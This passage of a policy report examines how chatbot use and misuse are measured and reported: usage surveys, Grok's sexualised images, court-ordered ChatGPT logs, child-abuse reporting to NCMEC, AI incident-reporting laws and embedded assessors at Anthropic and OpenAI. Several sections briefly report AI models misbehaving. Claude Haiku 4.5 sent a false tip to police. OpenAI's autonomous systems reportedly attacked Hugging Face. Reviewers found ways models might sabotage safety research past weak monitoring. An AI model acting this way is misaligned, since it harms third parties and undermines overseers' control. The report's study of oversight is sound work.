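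Estimates of health-related use also depend heavily on definitions. In the Rutgers data, 10.2% of conversations are mainly about health and medicine. The share rose to 22% when the same project used a classifier to check every conversation for health content and included emotional support. A 2025 study by OpenAI and outside economists put health, fitness, beauty and self-care at a combined 5.7% of messages. That study covered users worldwide and counted messages, while Rutgers covers Americans and counts conversations. The highest figure is nearly four times the lowest, yet all three may be correct. A health ministry that wants to know whether medical questions to chatbots are increasing should use one definition throughout.

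Southern (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Data* that information seeking makes up about one in five consumer messages in OpenAI's newer figures, roughly the same share as writing. No panel has published a matching category. The Rutgers team sorts by subject, so it puts a question about a rash under health, whereas OpenAI might count it as information seeking or practical advice.

Web traffic data reveal still less. Firms that track website visits can see that someone opened ChatGPT but usually not what they typed. According to *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* (Southern, 2026), OpenAI stated in autumn 2026 that ChatGPT's search-like queries amounted to about a fifth of Google's search volume, but outside traffic data gave a different picture. OpenAI counts every question that makes ChatGPT search the web. Someone who asks ten such questions while planning a holiday adds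 ten to OpenAI's count but may add only one visit to the traffic data. An outsider cannot convert one measure into the other without knowing how many questions people ask per visit, and only OpenAI knows that for all its users.

Routing services such as OpenRouter can compare rival models under the same conditions, which no developer can do. But their customers are unusual, so their data is a poor source on how patients, pupils or voters use chatbots.

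### Counting Grok's images on X

Outsiders could observe one of the worst cases of AI misuse so far much better, because it took place in public. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of women and girls to show them in bikinis, in underwear or nearly naked. Grok posted the results as public replies.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a random sample to estimate how many sexualised images Grok posted between December 29 and January 8. The group drew 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok posted in that period. An AI tool labelled 12,995 of them (65%) as photorealistic sexualised images of people, which suggests a total of about three million. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which suggests a total of about 23,000.

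The sampling error is easy to calculate. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* images, the margin at the usual 95% confidence level is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*).

With *p* = 0.65 and *n* = 20,000, this gives a margin of about 0.7 percentage points, or 30,000 images, either way. The estimate for children rests on far fewer cases, so its range, about 19,000 to 28,000 images, is proportionally wider. Neither margin includes labelling mistakes, which were probably the larger problem for the main estimate. If 5% of the images labelled as sexualised were mislabelled, and the tool missed no sexualised images, the total would be 150,000 too high. The group's definition also included people in swimwear, and some of those images may have been harmless.

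Despite these doubts, this is a better estimate of misuse than any in the developers' reports on banned accounts. It has a known total, a random sample and a stated definition, and a sceptic could have repeated it while the images were online. The group did not need xAI's permission or data.

The count excludes images that people made privately in Grok's own app or on its website. It does not show how many requests Grok refused, how many users were responsible or how many people they targeted. Because the group did not analyse the prompts, it could not say how many images altered a real person's photograph without consent and how many depicted somebody who did not exist. xAI had the records, and a regulator would want this information when deciding how to punish the company.

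Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, began an investigation in January and announced his findings on June 11, 2026. He concluded that xAI and X Corp. had broken the federal privacy law for the private sector and had launched the image tool without adequate safeguards, according to The Canadian Press' *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026). He cited outside researchers on the scale of the abuse, saying Grok had at one point made well over 6,000 sexualised images an hour. The estimate of three million in 11 days averages about 11,000 an hour, which is compatible with "well over 6,000". Such counts also differ in their periods and definitions.

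The commissioner recommended that the companies suspend the tool until all appropriate safeguards were in place. They refused, and he has no power to fine them or make them comply. Outside data had clearly shown the problem, but nobody in Canada could force the companies to fix it.

Public documents can also reveal less visible uses of chatbots. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran 3,068 documents from ten American and Chinese official sources through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. The detector flagged almost nothing in documents from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. In documents from 2026, it flagged on average about 7% of the Chinese text and 5% of the American text, with wide margins of error (2% to 12% and 1% to 11%). The Chinese internet regulator, which writes many of the country's rules for AI, had the highest share at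 13%. The detector found no sign of AI writing in documents from the White House's science office, though the sample included only five from 2026.

This method covers even users who would never join a panel. US agencies have to publish lists of their uses of AI, but the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The method still produced a score for the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, which was the second-highest in America (8%), though that result is weak because its margin of error includes zero. Atkinson and O'Bryan acknowledge that detectors are easy to fool, that independent tests of this one in Chinese are scarce, and that the results may reflect chatbot use by press officers more than by policymakers. Pangram's maker also helped to pay for the study. And the method finds only published text, so it would miss an official who used a chatbot to analyse intelligence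 or choose a target.

### Twenty million conversations in a copyright case

The largest known transfer of private chatbot conversations to outsiders was to lawyers. The New York Times and other publishers and authors are suing OpenAI in a federal court in New York for using their work to train its models. They wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their articles. The news organisations first asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work.

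Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this on November 7, 2025 and ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations after removing identifying details. In December she refused to reconsider, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on January 5, 2026. The conversations come from consumer accounts and date from December 2022 to November 2024.

OpenAI had argued that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. Wang answered that conversations in which ChatGPT did *not* copy an article may also be relevant, because they bear on OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. If OpenAI had chosen the relevant conversations, the plaintiffs would have had individual cases but no reliable total to compare them with, a problem that readers of threat-intelligence reports also face.

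To protect users, the court limited the sample to a small fraction of the tens of billions of conversations that OpenAI holds, required the company to remove identifying details, and relied on a protective order that restricts who may see the material and what they may do with it. Stein also reasoned that users had given their messages to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose telephone calls the police intercept. That is true, but few of those users can have expected a newspaper's lawyers to receive their conversations, and nobody asked their permission.

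Removing names may not protect users either. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with numbers in place of names. Reporters at The New York Times soon identified one of them, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, from her searches. A chatbot conversation usually contains much more about a person than a search does. If a woman writes about her divorce, her rare illness and her job at the only school in a small town, her neighbours would recognise her even after software had deleted her name and address. The protective order therefore matters more than the removal of names, and there would be no such order if OpenAI published such a collection.

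For regulators, the case weakens the argument that access on this scale is impractical. A company that can prepare 20 million conversations for its opponents in court can also prepare them for a health authority or a university. The sample is also large enough to measure rare events. A harm that occurs in one of every 50,000 conversations would appear about 400 times, and if the sample were random, the harm's frequency could be estimated to within about 10%. But the court ordered the disclosure for the lawsuit, so the lawyers may not use the conversations to study self-harm or election advice. The newest conversations are also now two years old.

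A safer way to give researchers access would be to keep the conversations on a secure computer, let approved people analyze them there, and release only totals after a privacy check. National statistical offices have long handled tax and medical records this way. This approach would protect users better than giving copies to several law firms, and Article 40(4) could provide the legal basis in Europe.

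### Independence by permission

Some researchers doubt that any arrangement the company has to approve can produce independent results. Michael Wagner, a communication scholar at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, used the phrase "independence by permission" in *Science* in 2023 to describe a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. He had observed the project, in which outside academics worked with employees of the platforms' owner, Meta. Wagner considered the research rigorous and trustworthy but advised against using the project as a model, because Meta had set its limits. The academics had the final say over the text of the main papers, but they depended on Meta's staff to tell them which data existed and to do much of the analysis.

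The objection holds even if everyone involved is honest. Outsiders who have never seen the database don't know which questions to ask, and the employees who do know have little reason to suggest awkward ones. A company can also decline the next project if it dislikes the last one's results, so researchers who hope to be invited back may choose safer subjects without being told to. Marsh raises the same concern about OpenAI's research with academics from Harvard and Duke, and about the economic indices, which are framed by the companies and focus on work.

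The reply is that cooperation produces data nobody else has. No panel could have told AlgorithmWatch how many prompts about the AfD Copilot received, and Anthropic's pilot let outside groups put questions to some 250,000 conversations each, which is hard to match with volunteers. Cooperation can also get problems fixed. After AlgorithmWatch reported its first findings, Copilot went from blocking about 35% of the election questions to about 80%, while the researchers saw no changes from the companies that had not worked with them. (Questions about particular candidates and parties still got through much more often.)

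Both sides have a point, but the objection is stronger for some kinds of research than for others. A company has little reason to interfere with a study of how many people ask about tax returns, so requiring its permission does little harm. But it is likely to refuse a study of whether its product makes lonely people lonelier, and the public would never hear of the refusal. A simple remedy would be to publish every request for data along with the company's answer, so that readers could see which subjects a company avoids. AlgorithmWatch did this informally by reporting who had helped and who had not.

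### A Google Trends for chatbots

In his September 2026 essay, Marsh proposes a public tool, modelled on Google Trends, that would remove the need to ask permission for each study. It would provide up-to-date figures on how people use AI to seek information, in enough detail to measure trends while protecting users' privacy. Google Trends has provided similar data on web searches for two decades. It takes a sample of searches, removes identifying details, sorts them by subject and shows how interest changes over time and between places, as the OECD explains in its methodological note *Google Trends Data*. Its topics combine alternative spellings and names in different languages, so researchers do not have to guess every way of writing "Alternative für Deutschland".

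With such a tool, AlgorithmWatch could have looked up the three German elections in an afternoon. A daily curve would have shown whether questions peaked before the polls opened or after they closed. The researchers could have looked up new topics as they noticed them, instead of having only one chance to choose their keywords. They could also have based their 817 test prompts on the subjects people were actually asking about. Marketers want such a tool too. Fishkin complains that companies can only guess how often people ask chatbots about their products, since no AI company offers an equivalent of Google's figures.

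A chatbot version of Google Trends would share some of its weaknesses. Google Trends shows relative interest rather than the number of searches, usually on a scale where 100 is the peak for the chosen place and period. If questions about postal voting rose from 20 to 100 in the week before an election, that could mean an increase from 200 people to 1,000 or from 200,000 to a million, and a regulator would respond very differently to the two. Researchers also have to think of a topic before they can look it up, so the tool would be poor at revealing new kinds of misuse. It would show only what people ask, so somebody would still have to test the chatbot to find out whether they get good answers.

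Privacy is harder to protect than with web searches, because people tell chatbots much more. The tool would have to base every figure on a minimum number of users, and perhaps add noise, as Google does in its own studies of Gemini. These measures would hide data on small towns and rare subjects, but not on an election in a German state. Propagandists might also use the tool to find out which questions voters ask, then fill the web with pages for chatbots to cite. They can already do this with Google Trends, so the added danger seems modest.

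Rutgers has built a small version, *State of the Prompt*, where visitors can type a question, such as whether older people ask more about health, and receive an answer based on published totals without seeing any conversation. It covers only a panel of Americans who use ChatGPT, but it suggests that the interface is not the difficult part of building a larger version, which would need the companies' data.

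A company that ran such a tool would still decide how to sort the conversations and which topics to leave out. Google makes the same decisions for Google Trends, which researchers have used for years with few ways to check it. For chatbots, researchers could at least compare the company's data with data from an independent panel. If questions about school fell over the winter holidays in the panel's data but not in the company's, the difference would need an explanation. The panel would be least useful for measuring fraud, abuse and other activities that people hide from researchers, so a regulator would need to inspect the company's records directly for those.

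## Legal duties to report child abuse material and safety incidents

American companies must report any child sexual abuse material they discover on their services. This duty has existed in roughly its present form since 2008, long before chatbots. The reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that Congress established to collect tips about abuse and pass them to the police.

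Under the federal statute reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*, a company must report apparent child abuse material as soon as reasonably possible after it gains "actual knowledge" of it. Since 2024 the duty has also covered child sex trafficking and the enticement of children. The company chooses whether to include the user's identity, location or files in the report, and must preserve the report's contents for a year. A service with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that. But companies do not have to monitor users or scan for abuse material, as PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A* notes, so a company that does neither will have little to report.

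OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) describes how the company compares uploads with the digital fingerprints, or hashes, of known abuse images, runs a classifier to find new ones, and uses its own models to detect requests for such material. Its child safety team reports both uploads and requests to NCMEC and bans the accounts. If the abuse seems to be continuing, investigators send a supplemental report with more detail.

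NCMEC then removes duplicates, labels the files and tries to work out which police force should get the case. According to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025, mostly from companies, and escalated more than 53,000 as urgent. About 77% concerned uploads by users outside the United States.

### What a rising count can mean

OpenAI sent NCMEC 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025 and 126,597 in the first half of 2026, an increase of 69%. The number of images, videos and other items it reported rose at almost the same rate, from 74,559 to 126,226. OpenAI can send several reports about one user, and it counts an image again if it turns up in a second account, so neither figure can be read as a number of offenders.

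The number of reports depends on at least four things:

reports = users × share who offend × share of offenders detected × reports per detected offender.

If the number of users and the share of offenders detected each grew by 30%, reports would rise by 69% (1.3 × 1.3 = 1.69) with no change in the share of users who offend. User growth alone could also explain the whole increase. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, so if it had about 530 million a year earlier, reports per user stayed the same. OpenAI publishes the 2026 count without the number of users or the number of images it checked.

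New image and video features also mean that OpenAI has more material to check, because offenders try new things with them. For example, OpenAI has found that some people upload abuse images and ask ChatGPT to describe them in detail, which they could not do with a text-only chatbot.

Counts can also fall for technical reasons. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that, in its own evaluation, flagged 48% fewer images than its existing tool but found about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 200 were abusive. The new one would flag 520 and still find about 200. A company that reported every flag would send NCMEC about half as many reports, even if its users behaved the same way. OpenAI has people who review flagged cases, so its own count should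 fall less.

At the same time, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would interrupt attempts to find abuse material with a warning and a 24-hour pause. OpenAI may close the accounts of users who repeatedly violate the rules, or report them to the authorities. If some requests that previously triggered an immediate report now get a warning first, the next half-yearly count of reports will be lower even if users make just as many such requests.

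A change in the law can affect the number of reports even more. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) shows that online platforms sent 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023, when reporting was voluntary, and 105,877 in 2025, the first full year after Congress made it mandatory. NCMEC considers the new figure a more realistic reflection of the crime. That seems right, but it means the twelvefold increase is not evidence that trafficking grew twelvefold.

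### Amazon's million reports

NCMEC received 4,700 reports connected to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon submitted 380,000 of the 485,000 reports received in the first half of 2025. When The New York Times published the figures for those six months, it described a flood of abuse images made by AI.

According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, Amazon had been scanning the data it used to train its models by comparing it with hashes of known images of real victims. Amazon said none of the material it reported was AI-generated. It had set its scanner to accept loose matches, which it admitted produced "a high percentage of false positives".

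NCMEC's form had a single box marked "Generative AI", which companies ticked for AI-made images, written requests, and old photographs in training data, causing confusion about what the reports contained. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had studied the form, calculated in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that at least 78% of the AI-linked reports in the first half of 2025 involved no AI-generated images. She pointed out that the mistake had lasted six months and had reached a press release for a Senate bill. NCMEC replied that it was rebuilding its reporting system to allow more detail, but that companies choose what to report. Amazon, for example, had not included the file or its hash.

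Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's tip line, told Bloomberg that Amazon's reports were "inactionable" because they contained almost nothing about where the material came from. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* reports Amazon's reply that it did not have this information and had told NCMEC so when it set up the channel in 2024. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of the false positives only in January 2026.

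NCMEC has since broken the 2025 reports down by type.

| What the AI-linked reports of 2025 concerned | Reports |
|---|---|
| Amazon's training data, without usable information | 1.1 million |
| Abuse material in other training data | over 12,000 |
| Users altering abuse files with AI tools, without written prompts | over 145,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse images from uploads and prompts | over 30,000 |
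| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse images | over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |
| Role of AI unclear | over 133,000 |

One version of NCMEC's web page on the subject gives the total number of AI-related reports for 2025 as 1.5 million, and another, NCMEC's *Generative AI*, gives it as more than 400,000. The lower total excludes Amazon's reports. Even without them, the number rose about sixfold in a year, so AI-related abuse is a serious and probably growing problem. The breakdown of reports by category is far more useful to a legislator than either total, although it classes a third of the non-Amazon reports as "unclear".

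NCMEC's statements about the quality of other AI companies' reports are hard to reconcile. McNulty said in January that, apart from Amazon's, AI-related reports came in "really, really small volumes" and with enough detail for the police. But NCMEC's annual report names 12 companies that made at least 100 reports and, in more than half of them, left out the information needed to tell where the offence took place. Four are AI businesses: Amazon AI Services, Character Technologies (chatbots), Invoke AI (image generation) and xAI. OpenAI is not on the list. NCMEC saw significant improvements from Amazon and xAI in early 2026.

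### Three laws on safety incidents

California and New York have passed laws requiring developers to report serious accidents and misuse involving their most powerful models, and the EU's AI Act contains a similar duty. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York's RAISE Act, whose final text is the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, apply to "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU's duty applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A voluntary code of practice details how its signatories can comply with the EU duty.

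| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
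| What counts | Harm from a "catastrophic risk"; death or injury after theft of model weights or loss of control; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | The same | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines or reasonably believes that an incident has occurred | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
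| Recipient | State Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Publication | Reports confidential, anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Reports confidential, anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | No routine publication |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

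Both states also require developers to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours about any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The two American laws define a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack, or the equivalent of murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human supervision; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

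Under these definitions, if a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights, California would require a report only if the theft led to death or bodily injury. The EU's code of practice treats the theft of weights as serious in itself and gives the developer five days to report it. New York requires smaller frontier developers to report too, but its fines apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

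Both state laws have faced federal opposition. President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI in December 2025, days before New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, as the National Law Review reported. The order could not repeal either law, since only Congress or the courts can override a state statute. New York finalized its law in March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the final version moved closer to California's but kept the shorter deadline. New York's new office may accept an equivalent federal reporting standard instead of the state's, but developers would still have to send the office copies of their reports.

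A bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would go further and let federal officials request code, data and model weights. Kwon and Casper (2026) object in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that officials would already have to know which companies to investigate, because models used only inside a company attract no outside attention.

### What the EU AI Office can demand

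The AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, powers that neither American state has created for its new reporting system. Under Article 91, the Commission can require a developer to supply documents and any further information needed to check compliance. If that information is not enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, using outside experts if it wishes, and demand access through the API or to the source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine. The Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

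These powers have applied only since August 2, 2026, and it is unclear whether the office has used them. The Act does not require the office to announce requests for information, so outsiders might learn of one only if it led to a fine.

They are also better suited to studying models than use. The office can evaluate a model to find out whether it will explain how to make a weapon, but not how many Europeans have asked it to. The office could ask a developer how it identifies serious incidents and what it found, because that bears on compliance with the reporting duty. A general request for figures on fraud or self-harm would be harder to justify unless the office could connect them to a systemic risk. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act may be the better way to get such figures, at least for ChatGPT.

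### Three events and the definitions

Anthropic banned a China-based studio that had used Claude to play invented characters on dating apps, deceiving at least 25,000 people. The case might qualify under the American laws, which list theft by false pretences, if nobody at the studio was supervising the messages Claude wrote. But losses would also have to exceed $1 billion, an average of $40,000 for each of 25,000 victims. Anthropic almost certainly had no duty to report the case in California, and New York's law would not have required a report either. A duty to report under the EU Act would depend on whether the victims' losses amounted to "serious harm to property". Outsiders cannot tell whether they did, because the Act sets no monetary threshold and Anthropic has published no estimate of the losses.

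These duties would have made no difference in the case of the Tumbler Ridge account, which OpenAI banned in June 2025, before any of them applied. A user who describes gun violence has not caused an incident under any of the definitions. The 24-hour deadline would not have covered such a threat either, because it applies only to something that already counts as a critical safety incident. The shooting itself would not have counted in California or New York, because a person carried it out with guns and ChatGPT did none of the three things on the list.

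In the EU, a developer might have had to report a similar shooting if its chatbot had contributed to it, because the Act covers incidents that lead to a death "directly or indirectly". Under the code, the developer would have had ten days to report after learning of the chatbot's involvement. A regulator could have learned from the report, but only after the deaths.

In the third event, which involved no malicious user, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders in July 2026. The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic disclosed the case publicly on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other cases in which Claude acted on real websites during tests and internal work. Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting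 and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

None of the laws would have required Anthropic to report the incident sooner. Nobody died or suffered physical harm. The American rule on deceptive models applies only when a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases a catastrophic risk, whereas Claude had misled the police. The small model may not count as a frontier model, since Anthropic has not published how much computing power it used for training. In the EU, the tip would probably have been reportable only if it had done real damage, for example by leading to the arrest of an innocent person.

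### What the duties leave out

Most misuse falls far below these thresholds. The thresholds in the American laws apply to each incident separately, so none of a thousand $1 million frauds would qualify, even though together they would cost a billion dollars. Nearly everything in Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports on banned accounts would also fall short, except perhaps a cyberattack that a model carried out largely by itself and that did enormous damage.

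The reporting duties also don't cover near misses, apart from the narrow rule on deceptive models. The Philadelphia tip did no harm because a filter caught it, but a better-written tip might have sent detectives after the wrong person. Aviation authorities collect reports of near-collisions because these are much more common than crashes and often have the same causes. An AI regulator that receives reports only of disasters will have very few cases to learn from.

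A Californian incident report also contains little. It must include the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The law doesn't require logs or a count of similar events. California's Office of Emergency Services could learn that a model had escaped its developer's control and hurt someone, but not whether this had happened once in a thousand uses or once in a billion. Large developers also have to send both states regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but Kwon and Casper note that these do not include the underlying test data.

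The largest gap in these duties is what the company never notices. California's deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, and New York's from when it determines, or has good reason to believe, that one has occurred. The federal duty to report child abuse material begins with "actual knowledge". A developer with poor monitoring can therefore comply fully while reporting almost nothing. Kwon and Casper found no provision for independent verification in either state's law. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation expects enforcement in California to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

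Some provisions partly check developers' control of this information. Members of the public can report incidents in both California and New York, though they will seldom know that a model was involved. California protects employees who disclose serious dangers or violations of the law, but New York's RAISE Act does not. The EU's code goes a little further by having developers consider sources beyond their own records, such as police and media reports, when they look for incidents.

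### The case against broader duties

Companies complain about the cost of reporting, with some reason, because these laws overlap. From January, one serious incident could require reports to three authorities on three timetables. But the current duties apply to few developers, the required reports are short, and such incidents should be rare. Regular statistics on ordinary misuse would cost more, but mainly in staff time, because automated analysis like Clio's is cheap.

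Privacy is a much stronger argument against broad duties to report individual users, as the debate about police referrals after Tumbler Ridge showed, than against duties to report totals. A regulator that wants to know whether fraud is increasing needs the number of cases, the number of users and the company's definition of fraud, not the users' names.

Large numbers of reports with poor information can overwhelm the people meant to act on them. Amazon submitted 1.1 million, an average of about 3,000 a day, and McNulty's staff could do nothing with them. A wider duty backed by large fines could make such reports common. Lawmakers can reduce the problem by requiring a minimum amount of information in each report and by separating different kinds of case on the form. Early improvements at Amazon and xAI suggest that companies can often supply more detail than they first do.

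Because companies must report only what they know about, the duty may also discourage them from looking. Just over 300 companies sent NCMEC a report in 2025, although more than 2,000 have registered to do so. Some of the others may have had nothing to report, and some may not have searched. Congress cannot easily solve this by ordering every company to scan, because courts might then treat the companies as agents of the police, and defendants could argue that the companies had searched their files without a warrant.

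The evidence on this incentive is mixed. Trafficking reports rose sharply after reporting became mandatory, and OpenAI and Amazon scan for abuse material although no law requires it. Concern for reputation, staff who care about the problem and fear of lawsuits can outweigh a company's wish not to know. These motives are probably weaker for harms that attract less public anger than child abuse.

Regulators could deal with the incentive more directly by testing how much misuse developers detect, since a company that stopped looking would fail the test. Suppose a regulator's testers made 1,000 fraudulent requests from ordinary-looking accounts and the developer's systems caught 600. The detection rate would be about 60%, give or take three percentage points. If the developer had recorded 300 genuine cases, the regulator could then estimate that there were about 500 in total. That estimate would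 be too low if real fraudsters hid better than the testers, but it would still be more informative than the 300 alone.

The law prevents such tests for child abuse images. OpenAI points out that testing its models with this material is illegal in the United States, even if the material is simulated. The company supports a New York bill that would legally protect responsible efforts to detect and report the material. NCMEC already holds millions of labelled files and helped OpenAI evaluate its new classifier, so it would be the obvious organization to run an independent test if lawmakers allowed one.

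## Outside assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that when AI companies write safety reports about themselves, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit." He proposed that every leading developer host embedded assessors. These are evaluators from other organisations who have access similar to an employee's and can publish their conclusions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on September 12 that OpenAI would do the same.

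Until recently, outside evaluators often got a model only in its final form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught that year's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some dangers may appear while a company is using a model only internally, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

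Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives another reason. The company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets outsiders see the material and publish reasoned conclusions. Public pressure also contributed, since both promises came after details of the Hugging Face attack alarmed people in the field.

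### The terms

On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal tools. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) details the terms. The six see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment team sees, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

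OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on November 16. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

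| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | METR's team sees most of what internal risk assessors see | Each assessor sees selected models, records and systems for an agreed study |
| Choice of assessor | Anthropic chooses the organisations | OpenAI chooses the organisations and, at least for Transluce, approves each person |
| Publication | No veto over METR, but Anthropic can require redactions in set categories and decides what belongs in them | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request redactions and delays |
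| Funding | Anthropic pays Accenture and is discussing trials that METR and other nonprofits would fund themselves | Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers its computing, equipment and workspace |

OpenAI's version falls well short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Even Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that such work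 has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

### Users' conversations are out of reach

METR's access at Anthropic excludes data about customers, legally privileged material and the architecture of the company's models. OpenAI's assessors work on "models during training and internal use", according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Transluce will read many transcripts from training and test runs. Apollo will look for misbehaviour in real use, but only use inside OpenAI.

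Neither company's published terms mention investigations of malicious users or decisions to ban them. Assessors working under these terms at OpenAI in June 2025 would have had no right to see the Tumbler Ridge account or the staff's debate about whether to call the police. They also could not have checked the company's estimates of how many users were in mental distress.

The arrangements are more informative when a model itself misbehaves. METR may publish analyses of incidents at Anthropic and of how the company's safeguards work. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police was an example of such misbehavior, since it involved no malicious user and no customer's data.

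Customers' privacy is a good reason to keep six visitors from reading chats, but a weaker reason to withhold totals, such as the number of accounts that classifiers flagged and the number that staff reviewed. It is unclear whether the exclusion covers these totals.

METR already has another way to study Anthropic's usage data, through the Clio pilot for outside researchers. But Anthropic requires METR to keep the embedded team separate from its other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects secrets, but it presumably also prevents the researchers who study what users do from combining their evidence with that of colleagues who see how the company monitors its models.

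### What the assessors found in Anthropic's private reports

The clearest benefit so far is that outsiders have been able to compare what Anthropic writes internally with what it publishes. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company's central estimate in the private version was just below twofold, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. The public statement was literally true, but readers would hardly have guessed how close the estimate was to twofold.

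The difference matters because Anthropic uses such estimates to judge whether its models have reached a threshold for extra caution. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

METR found something similar in an earlier review, published on October 20, of another part of the same report. The private text contained examples of worrying behaviour by models and of how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR's reviewers thought that the monitoring was weaker than the public version implied, and that two ways a model might sabotage safety research were more dangerous. They agreed that the overall risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities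 rather than to the safeguards.

Similar access to misuse records might well reveal similar gaps. An assessor who could read the unpublished cases of banned accounts could judge whether the companies chose fairly which cases to publish.

### The dispute over publication

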